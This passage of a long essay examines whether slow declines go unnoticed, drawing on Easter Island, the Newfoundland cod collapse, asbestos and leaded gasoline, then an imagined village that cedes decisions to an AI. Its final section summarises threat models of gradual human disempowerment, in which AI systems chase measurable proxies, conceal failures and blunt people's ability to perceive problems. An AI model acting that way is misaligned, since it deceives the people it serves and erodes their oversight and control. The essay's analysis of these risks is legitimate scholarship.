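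Mieth and Bork disagreed with Hunt and Lipo, arguing in 2010 that rats mattered very little compared with people. Rats eat palm nuts but leave mature trees standing, so they alone can't explain how quickly the forest disappeared. Charcoal becomes common in the sediments as palm pollen declines, and islanders burned palms to make room for crops and fertilize the poor soil. Hunt and Lipo accept that this clearing and the rats together destroyed the forest.

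The drought probably came too late to have killed most of the forest, if Diamond was roughly right that the palm died out soon after 1400. But researchers can't date the loss precisely. *A multi-decadal geochemical record from Rano Aroi (Easter Island/Rapa Nui)* (2021) describes the island's sediment records as hard to interpret because they have gaps, mixed layers and poor time resolution.

In earlier work, Hunt and Lipo argued that replacing the forest with gardens made the land more productive for people. They called the change a tragedy for biodiversity but a success for the islanders' way of farming. In *Re-evaluating Claims of Subsistence Change and Ecological Collapse on Rapa Nui*, a self-published analysis, Lipo and Hunt (2025) also deny that animal bones show the islanders running out of wild food. They think apparent changes in the bones reflect how the deposits formed and how archaeologists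 studied them. But Diamond's long list of losses includes every native land bird, the seagoing canoes and firewood. Whether the island declined for its inhabitants depends on how these losses weigh against the gain in farmland.

### What the islanders may have noticed

The forest also disappeared faster than Diamond thought in 1995. Researchers now date the settlement of the island to around 1200 or 1250, not 400. If hardly any trees were left in 1722, the loss took at most about 500 years, half as long as in his account.

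Suppose that 15 million palms disappeared over 400 years and that each islander could remember the last 40. If the same number of trees went every year, the first generation would have seen the forest shrink by 10 percent. People halfway through the period would have seen it shrink by 20 percent, and the last generation would have seen the remaining 1.5 million palms disappear. If the forest instead shrank by the same percentage every year, about 4 percent, each generation would have seen about four-fifths of the trees go within 40 years.

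In either case, the change from one year to the next might well have been below an islander's difference threshold. But Diamond's conclusion also requires that people compared each year only with the last few and did not believe or understand their elders. He supported this with an analogy to his eight-year-old sons, who, he wrote, could not comprehend what Los Angeles had been like 30 years earlier. That is weak evidence about adults who depended on wood for their houses, boats and fires, and who lived on an island small enough to cross on foot in a day.

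The loss of the palms fits at least four explanations, and each would lead archaeologists to expect something different.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| People did not notice | Early traditions that describe the island as always having been bare |
| People noticed but accepted the loss | Signs that people rationed wood or protected some groves while felling went on |
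| People replaced the forest on purpose | Gardens on burned ground, laid out soon after each fire |
| People could not stop the rats | Gnawed nuts and a lack of young palms before the main clearing |

More than one of these could be true. The first farmers may have burned the palms deliberately, their descendants may have worried about the timber shortage, and the people who cleared the last saplings may not have recognized them.

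According to Diamond's article, the islanders burned sugarcane scraps, grass and sedges when wood ran out. This shows that they knew they were short of wood, but someone who grew up cooking over burning grass might never have learned that there used to be a forest.

Easter Islanders claimed memories of visiting Sala y Gómez, an uninhabited reef 260 miles away and far beyond the range of the canoes that Roggeveen saw. If those memories were genuine, people had passed on knowledge of voyages that were no longer possible, which counts against complete generational amnesia. They could also see hundreds of abandoned statues that nobody could move any more. But remembering the voyages does not mean that they remembered the trees used to build the canoes.

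If later traditions do not mention the palms, that is not good evidence that earlier generations forgot them. Only about 110 people were left after the smallpox epidemic, so many stories must have died with the people who knew them. Archaeologists can't tell whether the islanders forgot the forest in the 1500s or lost the memory of it in the 1860s.

Physical remains are more promising. If researchers dated many burned palm stumps and the gardens on top of them, short gaps between the dates would suggest that people were deliberately making farmland. Gaps of several decades would count against that explanation. Dated nuts and traces of young roots could show whether the forest had stopped renewing itself before the clearing began.

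If rats had stopped the palms from regenerating by eating their nuts, the islanders may have missed the problem for a reason unrelated to shifting baselines. A grove of tall palms looks healthy even if no seedling has survived under it for 50 years, so even people who remembered the grove perfectly would see no change until the old trees began to die. Diamond's example of soil that looks fertile because it supports lush plants is similar, but on Easter Island anyone who picked up the nuts could have seen the tooth marks.

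In his 2003 lecture, Diamond made a similar claim about the Norse in medieval Greenland. He said they had difficulty recognizing that the climate was getting colder because the trend was slow and the weather varied so much from year to year. This is plausible. If temperatures fell by 1 °C over 200 years and yearly noise had a standard deviation of 1 °C, the trend formula implies that even someone with a perfect record would need about 124 years to detect the cooling. But in the lecture he infers the difficulty from the climate pattern and cites no evidence of what the Norse thought. A farmer can also respond to a run of bad winters without knowing that they belong to a trend, so a change in diet or livestock would show that people felt the cold but not that they recognized a lasting change. Greenland is an even weaker test of the link between noticing and acting, because the Norse could only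 have adapted or left if they had recognized the cooling, not stopped it.

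## Declines that were noticed and not stopped

A fishery is a better test of the link between noticing and acting than Greenland's climate, because people who see fish becoming scarcer can catch fewer of them. If fishers carry on as before while stocks fall, they may not have noticed the decline, as shifting baseline syndrome suggests. The main rival explanation is that enough people noticed but lacked the power, agreement or incentive to act, which is close to the failure Diamond thought most common.

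Even fishers who know exactly how fast a stock is declining may keep overfishing it if they gain too little from leaving fish in the water. Suppose 100 fishers share a stock equally, and a tonne of cod left in the water grows to 1.3 tonnes in a year. A fisher who leaves a tonne behind can expect to land only 13 kg of it next year, while a sole owner would get all 1,300 kg. *Unnatural Disaster* (2000), published by the advocacy group Probe International, argues on similar grounds that exclusive, permanent fishing rights would have prevented the collapse of Canada's Atlantic cod. But even a sole owner has a financial reason to catch everything if the fish grow more slowly than money in the bank.

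If people keep fishing a shrinking stock because they haven't noticed the decline, they should fish less once they see a trustworthy record of it. If they keep fishing because of their incentives, they should agree that the stock has shrunk and go on fishing. It is harder to tell the two explanations apart when people reject the record because accepting it would mean losing their jobs. They would then be wrong about the stock, but better data alone might not change their minds.

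### The cod off Newfoundland

The northern cod stock off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland yielded about 250,000 tonnes a year in the century before 1950. Foreign trawlers then drove the catch to a peak of 807,000 tonnes in 1968, but by 1978 it had dropped to 139,000 tonnes (Baird and Bishop, 1986, *Assessment of the Cod Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J+3KL*). Canada took control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast in 1977.

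From then on, the federal fisheries minister set the quota, and scientists in the minister's own department, the Department of Fisheries and Oceans (DFO), assessed the stock. DFO aimed for a fishing mortality, F, of 0.2. If fishing were the only cause of death, this would mean catching 1 − e^(−F), or about 18 percent, of the fish in a year. The table gives catches and quotas, in thousands of tonnes, from *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a background paper for Canada's parliament.

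| | Inshore catch | Offshore catch | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 81 | 57 | 135 |
| 1982 | 113 | 117 | 230 |
| 1986 | 72 | 179 | 266 |
| 1988 | 101 | 168 | 266 |
| 1990 | 113 | 106 | 199 |
| 1991 | 60 | 90 | 190 |

Inshore fishers, who worked near the coast with traps and gillnets, saw their catch drop by 36 percent between 1982 and 1986. They blamed offshore trawlers. In a DFO report, *Factors which may have contributed to the relatively lower inshore cod catches*, Lear treated the drop as a puzzle because official figures showed a growing stock. Lear suggested that cold water might have kept the cod offshore in 1985, but temperatures were about normal in 1986, when the inshore catch was even lower.

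The inshore catch had recovered by 1990, but the fishers were working harder for it. *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries* (Hutchings and Ferguson, 2000) records fishers' reports that catch rates fell by 40 percent for traps and 75 percent for gillnets between 1980 and 1991, although the fishers had switched to finer mesh and left their gear in the water for longer. A 75 percent fall in 11 years is about 12 percent a year, far steeper than Johan's loss in the invented village.

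In 1986 an association of inshore fishers commissioned a review from Derek Keats and other researchers at Memorial University of Newfoundland. They concluded that Canada's Department of Fisheries and Oceans (DFO) had consistently underestimated fishing mortality and that there were far fewer cod than it claimed. DFO dismissed the review as pseudo-science written in four weeks to serve the association's politics (Finlayson 1991, *The Social Construction and Reconstruction of a Scientific Crisis*).

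Yet some of DFO's own scientists agreed with much of it. Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich, in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?*, describe a 1986 internal paper in which George Winters, the head of a DFO research division, found that inshore catches fell as the offshore fleet took a larger share of the stock. That November, the official scientific advisory committee acknowledged that earlier assessments had overestimated the stock in every year since 1977. Catches in line with the target would have been 30 to 70 percent lower than the committee had advised. But it called the uncertainty normal for cod and repeated the earlier estimates of growth.

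### Why the assessors saw growth

The assessors relied on two indicators, research surveys and the catch rates of offshore trawlers. A catch rate depends on the efficiency of the boats as well as on the number of fish:

catch rate = efficiency × stock

If trawlers become 10 percent more efficient each year while the stock shrinks by 5 percent, the catch rate will be 30 percent higher after six years, even though about a quarter of the fish are gone. Something similar happened with the northern cod. *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990), the report of a panel appointed by the minister, found that Canadian trawlers had become much more efficient between 1980 and 1985. Assessors interpreted the better catch rates as growth in the stock. They could not easily check this against records from the earlier foreign fleet, because the two sets of records overlapped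 only in 1978 and 1979.

An underestimate of fishing mortality also inflates the next quota. In Harris's example, a catch of 150,000 tonnes removes 25 percent of a stock of 600,000 tonnes, but assessors think it removes 15 percent and conclude that the stock is a million tonnes. If they then allow a catch of 18 percent, the quota will be 180,000 tonnes, or 30 percent of the real stock.

The assessors also knew more about the past than the present. They reconstructed each generation of cod from the numbers caught as it aged, and needed about five more years of data before an estimate stabilized. DFO first put 1980 fishing mortality at 0.17, but had raised the estimate to 0.32 by 1987. It also raised its estimates for most other years. Jean-Jacques Maguire, who later chaired the advisory committee, told Finlayson that he and his colleagues had expected fishing mortality to fall once the big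 foreign trawlers left, and held that belief for five to seven years.

By 1986 the surveys indicated a decline since 1983, while the trawlers' catch rates indicated growth. According to Hutchings and colleagues, the assessors assumed the truth lay in between. The inshore catch rates might have helped settle the question, but the assessment did not include them.

Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, cautions that researchers have not checked every supposed lesson of the collapse against the data, and examines this one. The trawler data had some value. Harris found that the last two or three years of catch rates alone gave nearly the same fishing mortality for 1988 as the final official estimate. The data misled people mainly in comparisons between the fleet of the late 1970s and the later, more efficient one.

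A baseline error made the situation look even better. In 1988 DFO told the public that the stock had grown fivefold since 1976, when it was near its lowest point. But by Emery's figures, spawning cod had fallen from about 1.6 million tonnes in the early 1960s to about 400,000 tonnes in 1988. The quota of 266,000 tonnes was close to the old average catch, so it could look like a return to normal even though the stock was much smaller. A researcher who has since helped reconstruct 500 years of catches told Hakai Magazine that the baseline should start in 1508.

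But the officials knew about the huge catches of the 1960s and wanted to rebuild the stock, so this wasn't simple generational amnesia. Their larger mistake was misjudging how many cod there were in the 1980s.

### When the estimates changed

In January 1989, after improving their model and adding two more years of data, government scientists advised that the quota would have to fall from 266,000 to 125,000 tonnes to meet the target. The minister set it at 235,000, partly to "minimize job losses". This cut of 31,000 tonnes was 22 percent of what the scientists had advised. Harris's panel urged a further cut, which the minister rejected in March 1990 because of the hardship it would cause. By 1991 the quota was 190,000 tonnes, so it had fallen by only about half as much as the scientists advised in 1989.

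New information did change policy, but far less than the scientists had advised, which supports the explanation based on incentives. The fishery supported about 31,000 jobs, and a minister who cut the quota would cause immediate layoffs in return for fish that might appear years later. *The fall and future of Newfoundland's cod fishery* (2000) calls this kind of situation a policy trap, because heavy fishing creates more jobs at first but eventually crashes the stock. Canada also had less reason to hold back because other countries' fleets were fishing just outside the 200-mile line, where they took an estimated 48,900 tonnes in 1991 despite an international moratorium there.

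The northern cod case is an imperfect test, because the scientists' advice was less alarming than the cut they recommended suggests. In 1989 they said that the stock had failed to grow, not that it was collapsing, and Harris saw no immediate threat to its survival. In 1990 the advisory committee listed a catch of 100,000 tonnes as an option for 1991 but said there was no need to cut that far, so the committee of industry and government representatives debated only 150,000, 170,000 and 200,000 tonnes. *Northern Cod*, a summary from around this time by the American research program U.S. GLOBEC, forecast that the stock would grow if catches stayed near 200,000 tonnes.

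Political pressure may also have affected whose estimates people believed, in which case some of the measurement error lasted because it suited people. A witness later told a House of Commons committee that participants in industry meetings in the 1980s treated scientists with more respect when they brought good news. The witness said the participants spent most of their time arguing over who should get a bigger share, not how to restore the stock.

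By 1992 spawning cod were estimated at 72,000 to 110,000 tonnes, down 73 to 82 percent in four years. The government closed the fishery on July 2. Creeping normality is a poor explanation for such a fast final collapse. The causes of the collapse are still in dispute, and Emery lists cold water, seals and foreign fishing alongside quotas that were too high. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman found no sign in *Why do fish stocks collapse?* that a shortage of young fish was to blame, and their test would almost certainly have detected an overall reduction of 20 percent.

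Canada reopened the commercial cod fishery after more than three decades, with a limit of 18,000 tonnes. A year later it raised the limit to 38,000 tonnes, more than most groups had asked for, according to The Independent's *Politicizing science*. The new limit is only one-seventh of the quota in the mid-1980s. The stock has recovered enough for the government to allow fishing, but a quota is a political decision and doesn't measure how many cod there are.

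### Asbestos and leaded gasoline

Industrial poisons provide other examples of long delays between warning and action. The European Environment Agency collected several in its two *Late lessons from early warnings* reports (2001 and 2013).

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain introduced dust controls in asbestos factories in 1931, but the European Union did not agree to ban the remaining main uses until 1999. The delay was partly due to the harm being hard to notice, because asbestos diseases often appear decades after exposure. But the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed in 1955 that long-serving asbestos workers had a high risk of lung cancer, so ignorance is a weak excuse for the 44 years of delay that followed. Manufacturers profited from asbestos, while the workers who fell ill had little power over its use.

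Leaded gasoline fits the idea of a shifting baseline better. The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed. The United States began to phase it out in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996, and the European Union followed in 2000.

For decades, industry-funded researchers treated the lead they found in ordinary people's bodies as natural. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that these levels, though typical, were far higher than before people began to mine and burn lead. The specialists had good measurements but had been comparing them with those from an already contaminated population. The companies that sold lead additives had a financial interest in that baseline, which helped the error persist.

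### Whether noticing by a few is enough

Proponents of the shifting-baseline explanation can reply that the few people who noticed each decline early, such as a factory inspector and a physiologist, were not typical of the public. Politicians rarely impose large costs on an industry unless many voters want them to. Lower expectations can weaken public demand for action even when experts have the data, and the studies of willingness to pay for conservation suggest such an effect. A Canadian who heard in 1988 that the cod had increased fivefold had no obvious reason to ask for a smaller quota.

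This reply is more convincing for lead than for cod. Inshore fishers campaigned for years, and their criticism won growing support in the popular media. At the public hearings in 1989, Harris's panel repeatedly heard the complaint "we told them so, but they wouldn't listen." Wide awareness also does not guarantee action, since most Americans accept that the world is warming but disagree about what to do.

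A better test would be to show the same record to people with different stakes in the outcome. If perception were the only obstacle, they should all change their minds to a similar extent, but if incentives were blocking acceptance, people with nothing to lose should change theirs more. Something close to this happened in Newfoundland in 1986, when university researchers and inshore fishers accepted that the stock was small well before DFO did. But the fishers wanted a larger share of the catch, so they too had an interest in the answer.

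The table sorts these cases, along with two from earlier sections, by the obstacle that fits best.

| Case | Main obstacle | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Northern cod, 1977–1985 | Perception | Assessors mistook more efficient trawlers for more fish |
| Northern cod, 1986–1988 | Both | DFO discounted warnings from inside and outside |
| Northern cod, 1989–1991 | Mostly incentives | The minister made about half of the advised cut in three years |
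| Asbestos after 1955 | Incentives and power | Use continued for decades after proof of cancer |
| Leaded gasoline before 1965 | Both | Researchers treated contaminated bodies as normal |
| Montana mines before 1971 | Incentives | Companies knew that the law did not make them clean up |
| Easter Island | Unknown | Nobody recorded what the islanders noticed |

A shifting baseline explains only some of the cases where perception was the main obstacle. For the cod before 1986, the assessors' main error was in measuring the current stock. Leaded gasoline is the clearest case here of people misjudging what was normal, and correcting that mistake took evidence from before the pollution began.

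## When a change in values or habits counts as a decline

Patterson could correct other researchers about lead because a microgram of lead is the same amount in any century. Amounts of fish are easy to compare across time for the same reason, and people in both 1900 and 2000 would rather have had more cod in the sea than less. If their baselines differ, a record of catches can show who has overlooked a decline.

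Values, skills and customs are harder to compare across generations than fish catches, because they include the standards people use to judge them. A generation that saves less than its grandparents did may also think thrift matters less, and measuring savings can't show whether the change is a loss.

Suppose that over the next 60 years the people of Elin's fishing village hand over more and more to an AI system. At first it drafts their letters, including letters of condolence. Later they ask it for advice about quarrels, money and marriages. Eventually it makes decisions, such as who gets which berth in the harbor, and the elected council stops meeting. Elin, by then 84, thinks the village has lost its independence. Her granddaughter Ida thinks the old letters were clumsy and the old council was quarrelsome and unfair.

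In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine a similar community, where a "digital elder" has taught the children and advised the leaders for generations. They ask whether the community's young people might come to see the AI as an ancestor and feel a duty to care for it.

### Two standards, two verdicts

Elin and Ida can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the village has declined. Suppose they both score its independence at 8 out of 10 before the change and 3 after, and its harmony at 5 before and 9 after. Elin gives independence 70 percent of the weight and harmony 30 percent, while Ida does the reverse.

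| | Village before | Village after |
|---|---|---|
| Elin's weights | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| Ida's weights | 5.9 | 7.2 |

A better record of the past would not settle whether a change in values is a decline, because people who judge it by the old values and people who judge it by the new ones can both be right about the past. People tend to prefer a society that lives by their own values, so nearly every change of values looks like a loss by the old standard and nearly none does by the new one. But a change can be an improvement even by the old standard if the society had been falling short of its own ideals. People also don't always approve of the present, since most tell pollsters that morality has declined.

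Philosophers have studied the same problem in individual lives. A 2021 post on the Oxford University Press blog explains Edna Ullmann-Margalit's view that nobody can weigh the costs and benefits of a truly big decision in the usual way, because the decision will change the mindset used to weigh them. The post's example is a pass to Disney World that becomes valid only when its owner turns 80. Someone who loves Disney World today would pay a lot for the pass, although they can expect to care much less by then. Emigration is another example. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* cites research by Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift toward those of their new society.

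An emigrant decides to go, whereas nobody in the village ever chose between the old way of life and the new one. Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* contrasts decisions like the emigrant's with drifting, which better describes what happens in the village. An emigrant can also remember both countries, but Ida never lived in the old village.

One response is to stop asking which standard is correct. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) describe norms as social tools for living together that are often arbitrary and always changing. On this pragmatist view, the villagers should ask whether their new norms are useful. But Elin and Ida disagree about what the norms should be useful for. Leibo and colleagues also accept that norms can stabilize bad behavior, and calling behavior bad requires some standard.

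Asking whether people are satisfied doesn't help much either. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that if people's preferences result from how a system operates, satisfying those preferences shapes people rather than serving them. If the AI taught Ida what to want, her contentment is weak evidence that it serves her well.

### Standards that both generations share

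Elin and Ida may still agree about some things, such as health. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) argues that illness and undernourishment are bad for people whether or not they think of themselves as badly off. He suggests judging well-being by what people are able to do or be, such as being well nourished, reading and writing, taking part in the life of the community and appearing in public without shame.

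If more children in the village died after the change, both women would call that a loss. The other items on Sen's list are less neutral. Whether Ida can write depends on whether writing with the AI counts. What people are ashamed of also depends on custom, and in Ida's village it might be embarrassing to send a letter that nobody had checked.

Freedom from domination is another possible standard. In the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if they never do. A slave with a kind master is therefore still unfree. Having an AI draft letters gives nobody this power, and its advice gives little as long as people can ignore it. But if the AI made decisions, and the company that runs it could rewrite the rules for harbor berths whenever it liked, the villagers would be in the company's power, however fair the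 rules had been so far. Ida might accept this standard and reply that a majority on the old council had the same power over everyone else.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) propose a standard for judging the loss of a skill without judging the person's values. They argue that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has not lost power over their life. Losing a skill matters when people need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them. By this standard, it doesn't matter if Ida can't spell, but it may matter if she can't work out what she wants to say to a grieving friend. However, the standard gives no grounds for objecting if her values have changed and she acts on the new ones.

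A shared standard can also be wrong. Slaveholders and their children agreed about slavery for many generations.

### Wants that shrink to fit

Jon Elster (1983), in *Sour grapes*, starts from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, yet a utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would say that he loses nothing by going without. Adaptive preferences are preferences that people unconsciously adjust to the options they have.

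LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out that Elster's idea concerns only how a preference forms, not whether the person is badly off. Sen is more concerned with deprivation. People with few prospects may limit their desires to what seems possible and so avoid disappointment. He thinks severe inequality often survives by "making allies out of the deprived."

In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes meeting women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government program reached them, they apparently did not consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy. Like the children Kahn interviewed in Houston, they had little to compare their conditions with. After the program, they began demanding clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government.

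Nussbaum also repeats Sen's figures from a 1944 survey near Calcutta, in which 45.6 percent of widowers but only 2.5 percent of widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Sen concluded that the widows had quietly accepted their deprivation, since widows in India tended to have worse food and health care. But Nussbaum mentions no medical examination of those surveyed. Without one, their reports can't be checked against their actual health, just as fishers' memories can't be checked without a catch record.

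Some adaptation is harmless or even good. Nussbaum gave up her childhood ambition to be the world's best opera singer, and most people get over not being able to fly. She argues that Elster can't distinguish these cases from a serf who gives up hoping for equality unless he also says what people have a right to. That makes adaptive preferences less useful as a separate test, because whether an adaptation is bad then depends mostly on the list of rights.

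It also invites the charge of paternalism. *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, contrasts Sen with the liberal view that people's choices are a reasonable guide to what they value. Nussbaum mainly replies that governments should guarantee capabilities without making people use them, so a woman with a clinic nearby can still refuse treatment. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) says this avoids the problem only "to some extent", because her idea of choice emphasizes critical reasoning that many people do not practice.

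She also replies that the women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the improvements and would not go back. This is not fully convincing, because Ida would not go back either. The clean water is better because it prevents disease, whatever anyone has come to prefer. According to *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism*, Sen and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein both turn to democratic deliberation. That would be a good way to settle the matter in the village, unless everyone takes their opinion from the AI beforehand.

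As long as the villagers can write their own letters and simply prefer not to, they differ from the fox in the fable, who could not reach the grapes. The case would be much closer to the fable if nobody could restart the council and its former members said that self-government had been tedious anyway. Ida never wanted to govern herself, so she fits Sen's version, which includes lifelong habit, better than Elster's.

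### Would people accept the change if they knew its cause?

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, focuses instead on how people come to hold their values. In his account, people decide for themselves what is valuable if they would endorse their values after thinking about them (endorsement) and no influence would undermine that thinking (independence). He worries about covert influences, which explain a preference only while they stay hidden.

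He borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes advertisements for ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice. The audience want ice cream and suppose they simply like it. Once they learn about the advertisements, they must either find another reason for wanting it or disown the desire. Likewise, the fox can't sincerely call the grapes sour while knowing he does so only because he can't reach them. Someone who deliberately trains themselves to enjoy what they can afford doesn't have this problem, because they know why their tastes changed.

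A person's endorsement is not enough unless it is independent. In a case that Colburn takes from Marilyn Friedman, a woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but wishes she didn't have this disobedient desire. She endorses obedience because of her upbringing. Similarly, Ida might endorse the new village after reflecting on it in the way the AI taught her.

The philosopher Richard Brandt tried to remove such influences by calling a desire rational if it would survive repeated reflection on the facts, with no appeal to prestige, rewards or evaluative language. Nussbaum objects that this test would remove too much if it stripped out everything people learn from their culture, since children may also need to learn an aversion to cruelty.

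Another approach is to ask people beforehand which changes they would accept. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, stress that people have preferences about how their preferences change, and distinguish permissible change from manipulation. At 24, Elin might have been happy for an AI to alter her taste in letters but not her willingness to make up her own mind. Her answer would be free of the AI's later influence, but relying on it would give the earlier generation a veto over the later one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) warns that a system built to serve people's current preferences instead may shift those preferences in undesirable ways. To prevent that, someone would have to say which changes are legitimate.

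There is some evidence that people endorse AI help at first and regret it later. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. In one group of conversations, people asked for romantic messages, often 50 to 100 times or more, and appeared to send them almost unchanged. Some people who had sent AI-drafted messages regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

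In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm received more approval than average. The users who approved were not necessarily the ones who had regrets, so the study does not show how often approval turns into regret. Regret may also be mostly an early sign, because someone who has sent a hundred such messages may no longer find them strange and may stop regretting them, even if they are just as false to what the person feels.

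### Whether people can change back

When nobody can tell whether a change is good, it seems wise to keep it reversible, but a change isn't bad just because it is hard to reverse. As Nussbaum explains, Elster thought that preferences based on learning are usually permanent, while adaptive ones switch back easily, as with someone who may prefer the city while living there and the country after moving. It is good that the women in Andhra Pradesh are unlikely to forget what they learned about clean water.

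Temporarily reversing a change can still help identify adaptive preferences. The village could turn the AI off for a month every year. If people then found that they liked settling their own disputes, they had probably talked themselves out of wanting to. If they were relieved when the AI came back, they might really prefer it, or they might have lost the skills to settle disputes without it.

People can also easily miss the point at which a change becomes permanent. Suppose the council stops meeting when 40 people know how to run it, one of each age from 30 to 69, and each can teach a successor until they turn 75. From the sixth year on, the village loses one possible teacher a year, so no single year looks decisive, but only half of them can still teach after 25 years and nobody can after 45.

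### When abolition looked like decline

A baseline can shift because values have improved, so a shift is not by itself evidence of loss. In 1837 John C. Calhoun told the US Senate that slavery was "a positive good". By his standard, its abolition in 1865 was a disaster. A century later hardly any American would have agreed. People had come to accept as normal a society that would have alarmed Calhoun, and few could have explained why. This large shift in their baseline was one of the clearest cases of moral progress.

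Abolition also shows a weakness in the dilemma, which assumes that everyone in a generation judges by the same standard. Enslaved people who escaped or rebelled in Calhoun's time did not share his standard, and abolitionists appealed to ideals of liberty that many slaveholders claimed to hold. Much of the change consisted of applying an old standard to more people. Before accepting Elin's view of the village, a visitor should therefore ask the families who never got a good berth from the old council, or the people too embarrassed by their spelling to write letters.

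Not all of the tests work well for abolition. Abolition greatly reduced domination, and people who know exactly how it came about, including the war, still endorse it. But a rule that allowed only changes that powerful people had approved in advance would have let Calhoun veto it. A rule against irreversible change would also have counted against abolition, because abolitionists meant it to be permanent.

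### When standards rise

Standards for how people should treat each other have also risen in less dramatic ways. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that his field's concepts of harm, including abuse, bullying and trauma, had expanded to cover new kinds of behavior and milder cases. He called this concept creep. Bullying, for example, once referred mainly to repeated aggression among schoolchildren, but now also includes the mistreatment of adults at work. Haslam saw benefits in recognizing harm that people used to ignore, but also a risk of treating ordinary difficulties as injuries.

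Concept creep can make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose that in 1980, 10 percent of children suffered severe abuse and another 15 percent suffered only milder mistreatment. By 2020, severe abuse has fallen to 5 percent and milder mistreatment is unchanged. If "abuse" meant only severe cases in 1980 but includes milder mistreatment by 2020, the reported rate rises from 10 to 20 percent.

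| | 1980 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | 10% | 5% |
| Broad definition | 25% | 20% |

Abuse has fallen by either definition. But if researchers used the narrow definition in 1980 and the broad one in 2020, they would report that abuse had doubled from 10 to 20 percent. Using one definition for both years solves this problem, though it doesn't show whether the broad definition is better.

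A standard can also rise in one respect while it falls in another. Philosophers of technology use the term "technomoral change" when a technology alters the moral standards that people later apply to it. Ida may expect less independence than Elin did but more care. She may think it negligent to advise a friend about a divorce without consulting the AI, and so see Elin's generation as careless with other people's lives.

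### Where the verdicts differ

The table shows whether each stage of the village's change would count as a decline.

| Test | Letters | Advice | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elin's standard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ida's standard | No | No | No |
| Freedom from domination | No | No, if people can ignore it | Yes, unless people can overrule the AI |
| Adaptive preferences | No | No, if people have other sources of advice | Yes, if people accept the AI only because nothing else is left |
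| Endorsement with full knowledge | Probably not | Yes, if the AI steers people covertly | Yes, if people would object once they knew how they came to accept it |

Reversibility is not in the table because it affects how serious a mistake would be, not whether the change is a mistake. It is still a reason to worry most about the decisions, because a villager can relearn letter writing more easily than a village can rebuild a council.

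Apart from Elin's and Ida's own standards, most of the answers depend on facts that someone could record. The villagers could count how often they overrule the AI, how many of them could still chair a council meeting, and whether anyone has told them how the company trains it. Elin and Ida could both check such a record, though it would not settle whether independence matters more than harmony.

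## Whether AI-driven change in society could go unnoticed

The villagers could count how often they overrule their AI, but they would have no reason to start if they saw no problem. The fear that a whole society could drift in this way usually comes from two works. Both give far more detailed arguments for why people would fail to stop the change than for why they would fail to notice it.

### What the two accounts claim

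Christiano's *What failure looks like* distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Reported crime, for example, is easy to measure, but a police force can reduce it by discouraging reports. Christiano expects AI systems to become so good at pursuing measurable stand-ins that these eventually determine society's direction instead of people's intentions.

In Christiano's scenario, many people have "a vague sense that something has gone wrong", and some push for reform, though not in a well-directed way. Some governments slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily. Intellectual elites are honestly unsure whether things are going well, partly because people do get richer for a while. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when people generally agree that society has taken a wrong turn.

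Other passages in the post come closer to describing an unnoticed decline. Police might create a false sense of security by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. Legislation might keep voters content by "undermining our ability to actually perceive problems". People would still have a record to consult, but it would be wrong, as it would be if the fishing village paid its harbor office by the weight of fish it wrote down. In a comment below the post, Christiano also imagines people watching videos of what AI systems do and seeing nothing wrong, because the problem lies in facts too complicated for them to follow. People could miss the decline in either case without their baselines shifting.

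The period he has in mind could also be short, since he agrees in the comments that a much more obvious loss of control would follow, perhaps within about a year. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, thought the in-between stage would be unstable, because people who still had fairly trustworthy AI would use it to undo the damage, and people who had lost that power would go on to lose nearly everything. Creeping normality is a poor model for a disaster that unfolds in a year or two.

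In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask whether humans would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer "Not necessarily." Their question covers both noticing and coordination, but the explanation that follows is about coordination. Companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would weaken the people who might have restrained them. Everyone could understand each step and still be unable to reverse it. The Canadian minister who cut the cod quota by less than his scientists advised was in a similar position, though he had more power to act.

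Kulveit and colleagues give reasons for expecting people to miss the change. In the milder version of their scenario, rapid growth makes people better off in absolute terms, "potentially masking the underlying shift in economic power". They also argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. This is hard to appreciate, they write, "because we have never seen its absence".

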